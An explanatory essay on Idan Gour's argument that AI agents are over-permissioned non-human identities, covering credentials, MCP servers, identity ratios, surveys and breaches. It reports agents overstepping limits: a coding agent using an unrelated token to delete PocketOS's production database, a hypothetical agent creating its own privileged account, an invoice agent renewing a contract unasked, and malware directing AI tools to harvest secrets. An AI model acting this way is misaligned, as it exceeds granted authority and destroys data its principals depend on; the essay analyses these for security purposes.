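# Idan Gour on AI agents as over-permissioned non-human identities

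## Who Idan Gour is and what a non-human identity is

Idan Gour is an Israeli entrepreneur who co-founded Astrix Security, a company that finds and controls the keys, tokens and accounts that software uses to access other software. The security industry calls these non-human identities (NHIs), meaning accounts or credentials that let a system recognise a program rather than a person and give it access. Gour argues that AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out actions through tools to reach a goal, depend on the same credentials. He says companies often do not know which agent has which access, so stolen credentials and unintended actions do more harm. He was already making most of this argument about ordinary business apps in 2023.

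Gour spent about ten years in the Israeli army, mainly on the offensive side, and left as a major, he said in *Astrix Security on Threat of 3rd Party API Connections and Non-Human Identities*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Genealogy of Cybersecurity. He served in Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, and in other army posts, according to *Astrix Security*, a profile of the company by the start-up network ICON. After the army, he worked as a developer and product manager at Deep Instinct, an antivirus company that used deep learning. Around the end of 2020, he and Alon Jackson, a friend from the army, left their jobs to look for a security problem that nobody was solving. They talked to almost 150 practitioners over nearly eight months, he said in late 2025 on *Bridging the AI Security Gap*, an episode of the podcast Cyber Sentries. They founded Astrix in 2021, with Jackson as chief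 executive.

Astrix Security's company biography, *Idan Gour*, lists Gour as chief technology officer, while Cyber Sentries and Globes' *Cisco to acquire Israeli co Astrix Security* (2026) call him president. His title probably changed and nobody updated the biography.

On 4 May 2026 the networking company Cisco announced that it intended to buy Astrix. Peter Bailey, who runs Cisco's security business, wrote in the announcement that AI agents are now "using (and abusing)" the credentials Astrix protects. He gave no price, but press reports did. CRN's *Cisco To Acquire Astrix To Boost Identity Security For AI Agents* repeats a range of $250 million to $350 million that The Information had reported during the talks, and Calcalist's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million* puts the final figure at about $400 million. Calcalist prematurely called the purchase complete in May,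 but it has since closed. In its August earnings release, Cisco (2026) listed Astrix among the acquisitions it closed in the quarter that ended on 25 July. The release shows that Cisco spent a net $470 million in cash on acquisitions that quarter, after divestitures, but that sum also covers a second company, Galileo Technologies, so it does not establish what Cisco paid for Astrix.

Gour therefore has a direct commercial interest in his argument. Astrix, which Cisco now owns, sold the kind of product he recommends, and companies are more likely to buy it if they think their agents have too much access. Investors had put $85 million into Astrix according to Calcalist, or $91 million according to Globes. One investor was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and invested through a joint fund with the venture firm Menlo Ventures. Gour's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but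 it does mean that his stories about unnamed customers need outside support. That support is scarce because many of the people who count and study non-human identities also sell protection for them.

### Keys, tokens and accounts

An employee might want a calendar app to find meeting invitations in her work email and put them in her diary. When she clicks "connect", the company's mail provider shows her the permissions the app is requesting. Each permission allows one kind of action, such as reading mail but not sending or deleting it. If she agrees, the provider issues the app an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application act in another within stated limits. The app's server then presents the token whenever it fetches mail, and the provider checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

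The app never receives her password, which is the main advantage of this arrangement. But she logged in and completed any second check her employer requires only at the start. Anyone who copies the token from the app's server can usually use it just as the app does.

The app also sends reminders by text message. To send them, its developer signed up with a messaging company and received an API key, a string that lets a program call a service. No employee consents in this case. Such a key often has no expiry date and no named owner, and it keeps working until somebody replaces or revokes it.

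Now suppose the company runs a program of its own every night to copy everyone's meetings into the room-booking system. An administrator creates a service account for it, which is much like an employee's account but is used by a program. The program needs to read every calendar. If an administrator in a hurry lets it read all the mail too, the account is over-permissioned, meaning it is allowed to do more than its task requires.

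Last, the company gives its staff an AI assistant and wants it to move meetings on request. The language model can't access the calendar by itself, so it needs an MCP server. This is a program that connects an AI application to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for such connections. The server turns the assistant's request into a call to the calendar service and passes back the answer. Gour points out on Cyber Sentries that a server that looks up the weather may need no credential. But to read a company's calendar, a server needs a key or a token, which somebody has to give it.

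### Gour's case before AI agents

Gour recalls on Cyber Sentries that Astrix first talked about third-party risk, the danger that comes in through suppliers, until the security chief of an early customer complained that this undersold the product and suggested "non-person" or "non-human". Astrix used "non-human" on stage in 2023 at the Innovation Sandbox, a start-up contest at the RSA security conference. In *Astrix’s Series B Funding*, a post on the company's site, Tate (2024) reports that Gour said Astrix coined the term "non-human identity security". He does not claim that Astrix was the first to identify the problem, which companies had known for years under names like "technical accounts".

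That same year, he described the danger in a Security Magazine article, grouping seven attacks from the previous ten months into three types.

In a supply chain attack, the attacker breaks into a supplier and uses the access that customers have given the supplier. In April 2022, hackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to two popular developer tools, Heroku and Travis-CI, and used them to download data from dozens of code repositories on GitHub, the site where many companies keep their software. Similarly, an attacker who broke into the calendar app's maker could read the mail of every company that had clicked "connect".

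In OAuth phishing, attackers persuade the victim to grant them access instead of stealing it. In December 2022, attackers posing as legitimate companies enrolled in Microsoft's partner programme, which gave their apps verified status. They then asked corporate users in the UK and Ireland to consent to the apps' access. Gour blames "consent fatigue", in which people who see permission screens all day stop reading them. A second login check does little to help, since the real employee grants the access.

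The remaining kind starts with a token that a company made for its own use. Also in December 2022, an intruder used a compromised access token tied to a machine account to copy repositories belonging to GitHub itself, including those for its Desktop and Atom programs.

The seven cases don't all fit the label equally well. Gour classes the breach of CircleCI, a service that automatically tests and releases its customers' code, as a supply chain attack. It began when malware on an engineer's computer stole session tokens, the credentials that keep a person logged in after the password and the second check. This got past two-factor authentication, as Gour says, but the stolen login was a person's, so the case is evidence about employees' laptops at least as much as about software accounts. Non-human identities became involved afterwards, when customers rushed to replace the keys they had left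 with CircleCI.

He attributes this to a difference in protection. Companies often protect human logins with single sign-on (one managed login for many applications), multi-factor authentication (a second proof, such as a code on a phone) and brokers that watch the use of cloud services. Non-human identities have, in his words, "little to no protection". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, agrees that tokens lack the second factor, often have no expiry and generally permit too much, but adds that expiry dates and narrower permissions ease part of the problem. A program cannot answer a prompt on a phone, but a company can still limit what its token permits and how long it lasts. "Little to no protection" therefore describes common practice rather than something inherent in tokens. In Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*, a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers,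 96% said that people's accounts, too, have access far beyond what their roles require.

I think the better argument is one Gour made almost in passing on Genealogy of Cybersecurity.

 

A company's human resources system lists its employees, so the company can remove a person's account when they leave. There is no such list for software, so nothing similar prompts the company to remove a calendar app's account when people stop using the app.

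He gave two examples. In the first, an app by an individual outside developer had administrator-level permissions in a company's Salesforce system, which holds its customer and sales records. The developer could reach all the company's sales information, and nobody there knew. He added that connections like this are sometimes not even in use. The second example is the CircleCI breach (mistranscribed as "Circus.AI" in the podcast's automatic transcript). When news of the breach spread, companies looked for their connections to the service. Many no longer used it, but it still had access to their production environment (the live systems that customers depend on), their code repositories, or their Snowflake and Slack accounts.

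These are a vendor's anecdotes, without names or numbers, and neither ends in a theft from the company. Gour concedes that an app with sweeping access may not be using it. Still, forgotten connections are the easiest part of his case to accept, because they don't benefit the company and removing them takes little effort once they are found.

He also said in that interview that a person with no programming skill could now create a new connection by typing two sentences into a generative AI tool, a hint of his later turn to AI agents.

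### What the ratios count

Gour often describes the scale of the problem as a ratio. In 2023 his figure was 45 non-human identities for every human one. Gour (2024), in *How Astrix Will Use Series B Funding to Transform Identity Security*, put it at 50. By May 2026, news reports about Astrix put it at about 100. These figures do not all come from the same count, so they do not establish a steady rise.

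The 45 probably comes from CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022), a press release from another identity-security vendor. It is based on a survey of 1,750 IT security decision-makers, not an inventory of systems. Gour gave no source for the 50. The 100 is safer to attribute to his company, Astrix, than to Gour himself. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Astrix Security to strengthen AI agent discovery and governance* (2026) attributes it to the founders' blog post, but the post on Astrix's site, Jackson and Gour's *A New Chapter* (2026), contains no ratio. The founders wrote there only that these identities were "everywhere, growing fast, and largely invisible to security teams". Astrix did claim in its marketing that agents and NHIs outnumber employees 100 to 1, in product text that appears on Stryke Security's site.

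Other counts vary even more. Forrester's *The Key To Securing Machine Identities Starts With The Human Element* cites a Cloud Security Alliance ratio of 20 to 1 for 2024 and other estimates as high as 92 to 1. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) reports a rise in the ratio from 82 to 109 in a year. Cabra's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* reports that the vendor Entro analysed 27 million identities in real company systems and found a ratio of 144 to 1 for the first half of 2025.

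The surveys' figures differ sevenfold mainly because each study draws the boundary of the category differently, as Identra's *What is the difference between a non-human identity and a machine identity?* explains. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, includes AI agents. If a thousand employees connect the calendar app, counting apps gives one identity, while counting tokens gives a thousand.

The ratio depends just as much on how you count humans. CyberArk's respondents estimated that the average staff member has more than 30 digital identities. A company with 1,000 employees and 45,000 machine identities would have 45 machine identities per employee, but only 1.5 per human identity if each employee had 30.

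Even a perfect count of identities would not measure risk, because it gives them all the same weight. In a Cyber Daily opinion piece, the security vendor Delinea objects to putting a temperature sensor, a service account and an autonomous AI agent in one category, since they need different protection. The count can also rise while the danger falls. Suppose forty programs share one administrator key, and the company replaces it with forty separate credentials, each valid for one task and one hour. The company now has forty identities instead of one, but a thief who copies any of them gets far less access. Gour's Salesforce story shows that one identity can also be a large risk, since a single app was enough to expose all of a company's sales records.

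The ratio does support his more modest claim that tracking these identities by hand never kept pace with their number. At the lowest published figure, 20 to 1, a company of 5,000 people would have 100,000 of them, too many to review in a spreadsheet. But to know which ones are dangerous, the company would have to find out what each permits, who could copy it and whether anyone still needs it.

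## Why Gour counts AI agents as non-human identities

Gour first brought generative AI into his argument as a quick way to build connections between applications. The two-sentence app he described on Genealogy of Cybersecurity in 2023 replaced work in Zapier or Workato, tools for linking applications without writing code. The AI had no role after the app was built, and the company then had an ordinary integration with an ordinary token.

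By January 2024, people were connecting the AI tool itself. In *Practical Ways to Combat Generative AI Security Risks* (2024), Gour describes an employee who links a new AI tool to the company's Slack without thinking about the permissions it receives. He advises companies to list their AI tools, give them as little access as possible and remove unused connections. The same advice would apply to a calendar app, and he does not mention agents.

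AI agents appear that December in Gour's post about Astrix's new funding. He cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028, called agents virtual "employees", and said their spread was multiplying non-human identities. He didn't explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. An agent that takes over part of somebody's job needs access to the systems that person used, and each of those systems will require a credential.

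After that, agents became the main focus. The show notes for theCUBE's April 2025 interview, *Idan Gour, Astrix Security*, describe Astrix as building the identity infrastructure for agents' access. Agents take up most of his Cyber Sentries interview in late 2025. In a March 2026 announcement carried by Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents*, he said, "Agents don't just read anymore. They write, delete, and execute across systems."

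In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey that the identity vendor Aembit commissioned, 85% of organisations said they used agents in live systems. But the survey counts a company with one agent the same as a company with thousands, and Gartner's forecast concerns the share of software products, so we can't use the survey to judge whether that forecast is on course.

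### An actor and its credentials

On Cyber Sentries, Gour called an AI agent "a type of non-human identity using non-human identities and tokens and credentials", and added that each company sees this a little differently. The definition sounds circular because the industry uses "non-human identity" both for a program that acts and for the accounts and keys it uses to authenticate to other systems. A program is easier to confuse with its accounts than an employee is with her staff pass, because a simple script often uses one service account for everything.

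An agent may have many credentials. If the assistant that moves meetings also texts the participants and changes the room, it needs an OAuth token for the calendar, an API key for the messaging company and a service account on the booking system. If 200 employees have each connected a calendar, it has 200 calendar tokens and 202 credentials in all. Several agents may also be using a single credential, since 43% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey said their agents relied on shared service accounts.

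A company therefore needs separate lists of its agents and its credentials, because it can't work out either from the other. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies deploying agents, treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations. A token issued to another service may still work after the agent has stopped, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

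Agents could also create new credentials themselves. In *AI Agents*, written for the vendor Oasis Security, Dern (2025) imagines an agent that shuts down idle machines to cut cloud costs. It lacks permission to shut down some of them, so it creates a new account that has the permission, finishes the job and leaves the account behind. This hypothetical works only if someone has already let the agent change the company's access rules.

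Gour bases his case mainly on credentials. In a product announcement from Astrix Security (2025), he said that non-human identities "define precisely what your AI agents can and cannot do". "Precisely" is too strong, because credentials limit which systems an agent can reach and what those systems will accept from it, but don't determine what anyone has asked it to do.

OpenAI illustrates the gap with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. If the vendor and amount are within its limits, the payment goes through. But renewing also means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do. A fixed script would have stopped because its rules don't cover renewals, and an employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked somebody. An agent can improvise like an employee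 and work as fast as a script, but it may not stop where either of them would.

An agent may also be a delegate, depending on whom it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) requires that outsiders can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that it has the permissions it needs. An invoice agent that runs every night under its own account acts for the company and not for any particular user. The calendar assistant could be a delegate if the calendar service can check whose meeting it is and which program is moving it.

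### "Identity is behavior"

Gour answers the point that permissions don't tell you enough. "Identity is behavior," he said in a December 2024 New York Stock Exchange interview, which Tate summarises. He means that a security team should judge an identity by what it does as well as by what it is permitted to do.

The calendar app's server normally uses its token to fetch a few new messages each day. If a thief in another country used the same token to download five years of mail one night, the request would still be valid and the permissions unchanged, so only the change in behaviour would reveal the theft. Astrix was already monitoring behaviour before agents. Gour said in 2023 that it looked at how much each connection was used, what it was allowed to do and what its "regular behavior" was.

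The method works best for fixed software. A program that copies meetings at two o'clock every morning has an obvious normal pattern, so any departure from it is worth investigating. An agent may read contracts on Monday and customer complaints on Tuesday because people asked it to, so unusual activity is weaker evidence of trouble. The slogan also can't be literally true, because a team can't compare an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour without knowing which actions were the agent's. If five agents share a service account, the record mixes their actions together.

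### Whose name is in the log

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent uses the developer's own access token. The code repository's log shows the developer's name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) calls the agent's action "indistinguishable, in every downstream log" from the person's. The agent can also do whatever the token permits. The developer may have wanted only a draft for review, but if her token lets her merge code into the main version, the repository will accept a merge from the agent.

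Gour's definition handles half of this well by treating the agent as a separate actor, which the log does not do. But the credential belongs to a person, so a company that lists only its service accounts and application keys will miss the agent. Astrix deals with this by counting personal access tokens as non-human identities and by collecting data from employees' computers, where it can find agents running inside code editors.

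It is common for agents to operate under a human user's identity. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 31% of organisations said they allow it. The survey's most quoted result is that 68% can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. According to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026), the survey's wording was "very clearly", so the 68% may include companies that can usually tell them apart.

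A support agent might serve thousands of customers. In the simplest design, it has one service account that can read every customer's orders. The log records each request under the agent's name, and the agent's permissions apply. If customer A gets the agent to show customer B's orders, the database allows the request because the agent has permission to read both customers' orders.

Alternatively, the agent could store each customer's login and use the right one. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines how this goes wrong, using a shared store of logins from 99 users of AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Before each task, the system retrieves the notes that seem most relevant and puts them in the agent's prompt, and these may include another user's login. In the paper, the rate of harm is how often such a login reaches the prompt, times how often the agent then uses it, times how often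 that changes something in the victim's account. An agent that uses the wrong login acts with the victim's permissions, and its actions are logged under the victim's name.

A better design identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent, in separate fields of the token. The service can then apply the user's limits and still record that an agent made the request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper with Tobin South as lead editor, contrasts this design with impersonation.

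Gour's definition leaves out the customer. Astrix maps each agent to a human owner who is accountable for it, but the owner of a support agent is probably a manager in the support department, while the customer it acts for changes with every conversation.

The third case is an agent that calls another agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Agent A asking Agent B to delete a file. Unless B passes on something that identifies A, the file store logs B's name and applies B's permissions. If B is allowed to delete the file, the deletion goes through even if A had no right to delete anything. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

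Gour's phrase happens to fit this case, since A is a non-human identity using another one, but it doesn't help identify who wanted the file deleted. For that, the guide recommends logging the calling agent, the task, the token, the time and the outcome, with a shared number that links every step of the job. The permissions need attention too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that limit the authority passed to each agent, for instance with tokens whose permissions an agent can reduce but not expand before passing them on.

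*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. This figure doesn't support the paper's inference that accountability may be missing in about three-quarters of deployments, because a company that can trace its agents everywhere except in one old system would fall outside the 28%.

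### Machine, employee or both

Lavi Lazarovitz, who runs research at the identity security company CyberArk, classifies agents differently, as both machine and human identities. In CyberArk's *Why agentic AI is changing the security risk equation* (2025), he says that an agent needs credentials around the clock, like a machine, but often works in a browser on a user's behalf. An agent in his browser or code editor "uses my permissions", which he compares to having a rogue administrator inside the company. This describes the coding agent better than Gour's definition does, and it means that a company has to monitor its employees' own sessions as well as protect keys and service accounts.

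Dern argues against managing agents as employees, in response to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who had said that companies would "onboard" agents as they do staff. Some of her reasons are weak. She says agents don't use usernames and passwords, but in another Cloud Security Alliance survey 43% of organisations used or planned to use them for agents. She also says agents have no designated owner and no offboarding process. That is true in many companies, but it is a reason to copy what they do for employees. Her better argument is that an agent doesn't bring a person's judgement to an unclear instruction, so a company can't give it a broad role and trust it to hold back. She thinks companies should instead enforce narrow permissions and track every account an agent creates.

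Chandra Gnanasambandam, chief technology officer of the identity company SailPoint, takes nearly the opposite view. In SiliconANGLE's *How SailPoint is taming the 'wild west' of agentic AI* (2025), a segment that SailPoint sponsored, he calls agents "a digital workforce" and wants to match each one's permissions to those of the person it represents. He admits that this is a hard engineering problem. It would improve the support agent, because customer A could no longer reach customer B's orders. It would do little for the coding agent, whose problem is that it already has its developer's permissions. Most companies also say their employees have too much access, so a perfect match would copy the excess. The nightly invoice agent represents no particular person, so it has no one's permissions to match.

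OpenAI's position is the closest to Gour's. Its guide says companies should give agents their own identities, treat them as "non-human" and keep them separate from workforce identities. Unlike Gour's definition, it also includes the task and the user or system that started it in the record.

Gour isn't strict about the boundary between human and non-human identities. Astrix's chief executive, Alon Jackson, told Globes in 2025 that the company helps customers manage non-human identities "just like human identities", and Gour said on Cyber Sentries that agents need auditing "just as humans are". His example was a listed company, whose agents must not change the figures in its financial reports just because they "think" other numbers would look better. If an auditor found a changed figure, good records of the kind Gour wants would let her identify the agent and the account it used. She would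 still need to find out whether anyone had asked the agent to work on the reports and, if so, who.

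## How agents come to hold too much access, and what can follow

Gour has never set out his argument about agents step by step. Reconstructed from his interviews and posts, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI agents act on a company's systems through credentials.
2. These credentials often permit more than the agent's task requires, or lie where somebody could copy them.
3. Companies often don't know which agents hold which credentials.
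4. Whoever holds a credential can do whatever it permits.

So a theft or a mistake can reach as far as the credential's permissions, however small the agent's task was.

The conclusion doesn't depend on premise 3, because a company's ignorance doesn't change what a credential can do. Ignorance helps explain why companies leave excess access in place and respond slowly when something goes wrong. Gour gives it more weight, saying on Cyber Sentries that "not knowing is probably the biggest risk".

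Premise 1 holds for most useful agents, but not all. Tal Skverer, a researcher at Astrix, points out in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025) that some MCP servers run on the user's own computer and work directly with the user's files or browser. An agent connected to one of these could delete a folder of documents without using any key that a security team could list. Other servers require no credentials. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 687 tools on internet-facing MCP servers that offered to run system commands for anyone who connected.

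### Over-permission and exposure

Premise 2 combines two separate faults, exposed credentials and excessive permissions. A thief who finds a web-search key in a public file can only run searches at the owner's expense. An agent with an administrator token could wipe the company's records, even if the token is kept in a well-guarded vault. Moving the token to a better vault would not reduce what the agent can do with it. That requires narrower permissions, which would not hide an exposed key.

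On Cyber Sentries, Gour gives an example of excessive permission and one of exposure. In the first, a hypothetical agent is permitted to alter a listed company's financial figures, so the harm can occur without anyone stealing anything. In the second, he warns about MCP servers that keep their keys in plain files on employees' laptops. He doesn't say how much those keys permit.

Over-permission is harder to measure because it depends on the task. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it for agent "skills", which are bundles of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. They consider only sensitive actions, such as reading private data, sending data elsewhere or running commands. Such an action is over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or the agent could have fulfilled the request without it. To test the second condition, they remove the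 action, rerun the task and check whether the user still gets what she asked for.

One skill in Wu and colleagues' collection records a user's working sessions and draws a chart of them. It also includes instructions for the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with the computer's network settings and command history. Wu and colleagues confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or just under 10%. The count covers only what skills do, so it leaves out excess permissions that no skill uses.

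On this definition, the same permission can be excessive for one task and necessary for the next. A script that copies meetings every night has one task, so an administrator can work out once what it needs, but an agent gets a new task with each request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that this flexibility tempts developers to grant a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. A general-purpose agent with fixed credentials will therefore almost always have more access than its current task requires. That makes premise 2 easy to accept, but a percentage of "over-permissioned agents" is hard to interpret unless its source specifies the task. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, repeats a claim that 90% of agents have broader permissions than they need. He credits it to unnamed "reports" and doesn't define the excess.

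### How much excess access agents have

Excess access was a problem long before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis that found cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

*99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a report by the vendor BlueFlag Security, which provides the most direct 2026 measurement of agents' access. In that report, 68% of the developer and service accounts that coding agents ran under had administrator permissions. In six out of ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every code repository. Some jobs require administrator permissions, so the 68% may include accounts that needed them. But writing and reviewing code seldom requires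 them, and it would be surprising if most of those agents had needed them. A coding assistant that runs under a developer's account also inherits that developer's permissions, and the report found that the average developer had not used 61% of theirs.

Two studies of public configuration files give very different figures for a narrower permission, the right to run commands on a computer without asking first. UpGuard (2026), another vendor, examined more than 18,000 files and reported that one in five developers had let coding agents perform high-risk actions without restriction. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the software company Red Hat, found broad permissions of this kind in 2.5% of 2,660 agent set-ups.

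Part of the gap arises because many of the set-ups counted had no settings file where such a grant could appear. Among the 533 that had settings or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points), the share was 12.6%. The share also depends on what is classed as dangerous. Kapner and colleagues at first included one common file-search command because it can launch other programs, but withdrew 62 findings after learning that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't automatically approve that use. Neither study shows what the agents' keys permitted in outside services, so neither can confirm or refute the BlueFlag figures.

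Excess access has survived for so long partly because the people and programs that have it mostly don't use it, but an agent may use it the first time something doesn't work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies the same tendency in simulation, including cases where an agent turns to a more powerful tool after a weaker one temporarily fails.

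### Where the credentials lie

Gour's evidence on exposure comes from Skverer's study, which Astrix published in October 2025. Skverer's team collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each README, the file with instructions for installing and using the software. The model judged whether the repository was a real MCP server, what credentials it needed and how it received them.

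About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% used static ones (API keys or personal access tokens), 8.5% used OAuth and 26.4% were classed as "unknown". These three shares add up to 88%, so they are almost certainly shares of all servers. If so, about 60% of the servers that needed credentials used static ones, or as many as 90% if every unknown case was static too.

Skverer thinks the model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials at all. The team also wanted to separate tools that only read data from tools that change it, but the READMEs didn't contain enough information. The study is therefore evidence of exposure but not of over-permission, since it counts a static key that can read one public calendar the same as one that can delete a customer database.

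The numbers are also only indirect evidence of exposure. A "static" credential is long-lived, but it can still be kept in a vault. The study also found that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This is risky if the value comes from an unprotected file. But Astrix's remedy, the MCP Secret Wrapper, also fetches keys from a vault and delivers them in environment variables, so the 79% can't all be counted as exposed.

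On Cyber Sentries, Gour rounded the 88% up to "about 90%" and said that the "majority" of servers needing credentials use "hard coded" ones. That matches the 60% if "hard coded" means static. Strictly, a hard-coded key is written into a program's source code, so replacing it means changing the program. But Gour then described keys kept in JSON or environment files, which hold a program's settings. Anyone who can read such a file can copy the key, but the owner can replace it in a minute.

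Others have found the same habit. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, report that the security vendor Trend Micro analysed 19,402 MCP servers and found that 48% recommended passing secrets through an environment file. In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, the security firm Trail of Bits looked at individual products and found that on a Mac, any user or program could read the file where the Claude Desktop application kept its MCP settings, including any keys in it. Some coding tools also saved whole conversations in readable logs, including any keys that users had typed into the chat. Trail of Bits doesn't estimate how common these problems are.

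The firmest evidence of exposure is a count of published keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid. According to the company's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, about 11% of the valid secrets were keys to the Brave search service, and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which contain what a program needs to log in. A leaked search key may cost its owner some money, but a leaked connection string could give a stranger the owner's data, so exposure and permission need to be measured separately.

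Switching to OAuth would not by itself remove either fault. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. OAuth permissions can also be too broad. *OAuthHub* (2026) gives the example of Canvas, a teaching platform that requests full access to a user's Google Drive, although it only reads files so that students can select one to submit.

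### What companies know about their agents

Gour supports premise 3 with an anecdote about a company that told Astrix there were "no AI agents here". Astrix offered to check and found a great many, though the exact number is unclear. The transcript has Gour saying "hundreds of thousands" as the host interrupts him, which may be a mishearing of "hundreds, thousands", and the host later speaks of 100. Gour adds that these were language models with access to various resources, so some may not strictly have been agents. He thinks the early, experimental phase may be the most dangerous because nobody is watching, and he criticises companies that plan to secure their agents once the technology matures.

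Larger counts suggest the same thing, though they also come from vendors. BlueFlag found unapproved coding agents in 83% of the organisations it measured, but most of those organisations had no list of approved tools, so "unapproved" may often mean only that nobody had made a decision. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports another survey, in which 49% of organisations said they could audit every action their agents took, while 70% let agents act without human sign-off. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review.

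Forgotten agents are a clearer case. The vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Some of these will be quarterly jobs, but 44% had not run for 180 days, which a quarterly schedule can't explain. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start if someone outside the company sent a request to the right address, even without proof of identity. Gour made the same complaint earlier about unused app connections, but here an outsider can use some of the connections without first stealing the token.

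### What a thief can do with a token

Ganesan (2026) writes in *Agent Authenticator* that most keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which a holder can use "from any machine, for anything they permit" (premise 4). Ganesan also describes an exception, in which a service ties a token to a private key and requires proof of that key with each request. If the private key never leaves a secure chip in the agent's computer, a thief who copies the token can't use it elsewhere. The agent can still use the token, so binding it doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes.

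The largest test of the argument was the August 2025 breach of Salesloft Drift, a marketing product that puts an AI chatbot on companies' websites and connects it to systems such as Salesforce. *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, moved from there into Drift's cloud systems and stole the OAuth tokens that customers had issued to the product. The breach exposed more than 700 organisations. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself, because the tokens were valid.

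The breach shows that permissions do limit a theft. The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection, and Larsen and colleagues say these could open only the Google accounts that someone had connected to Drift. But the exported Salesforce data contained further credentials, and the attackers searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A theft can therefore reach beyond the stolen token's permissions, so Gour's conclusion is slightly too weak.

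In other respects the case supports Gour less than it seems to. The chatbot's AI played no part in the attack. A calendar app with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thieves, and the route through a supplier is the one he described in 2023. The stolen tokens used OAuth, the method that Skverer's study treats as best practice, and the thieves took them from a supplier's cloud, not an employee's laptop. Larsen and colleagues don't compare what the tokens permitted with what Drift needed, so the breach is firm evidence of exposure but not of over-permission. Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, blames the age of the tokens, many of which were months old. But Drift was a working product that needed valid tokens, and their age alone doesn't show that customers should have revoked them.

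Gour mentions a later attack, on the software company Gainsight, which he says happened the week before his Cyber Sentries interview. He cites it as proof that supply chain attacks continue but doesn't explain how it worked, so it adds little to the Drift case.

A 2025 attack on developers' computers fits his warning about laptops better. Criminals published malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool. Ganesan reports that the malicious software collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by directing AI tools already installed to search for secrets. Agents made this exposure easier to exploit but didn't create it, since developers had kept keys in readable files long before MCP.

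### When nobody steals anything

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched the code for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume, which contained live data. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

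The token had both faults described in premise 2. It was exposed, since the agent could read it, and it was over-permissioned. Somebody had created it to add and remove web domains, but bubbles.town, a news aggregator, reports that it could also delete live storage volumes. The agent would not have found the token if the company had kept it in a vault, and Railway would have refused the deletion if the token had permitted only changes to domains.

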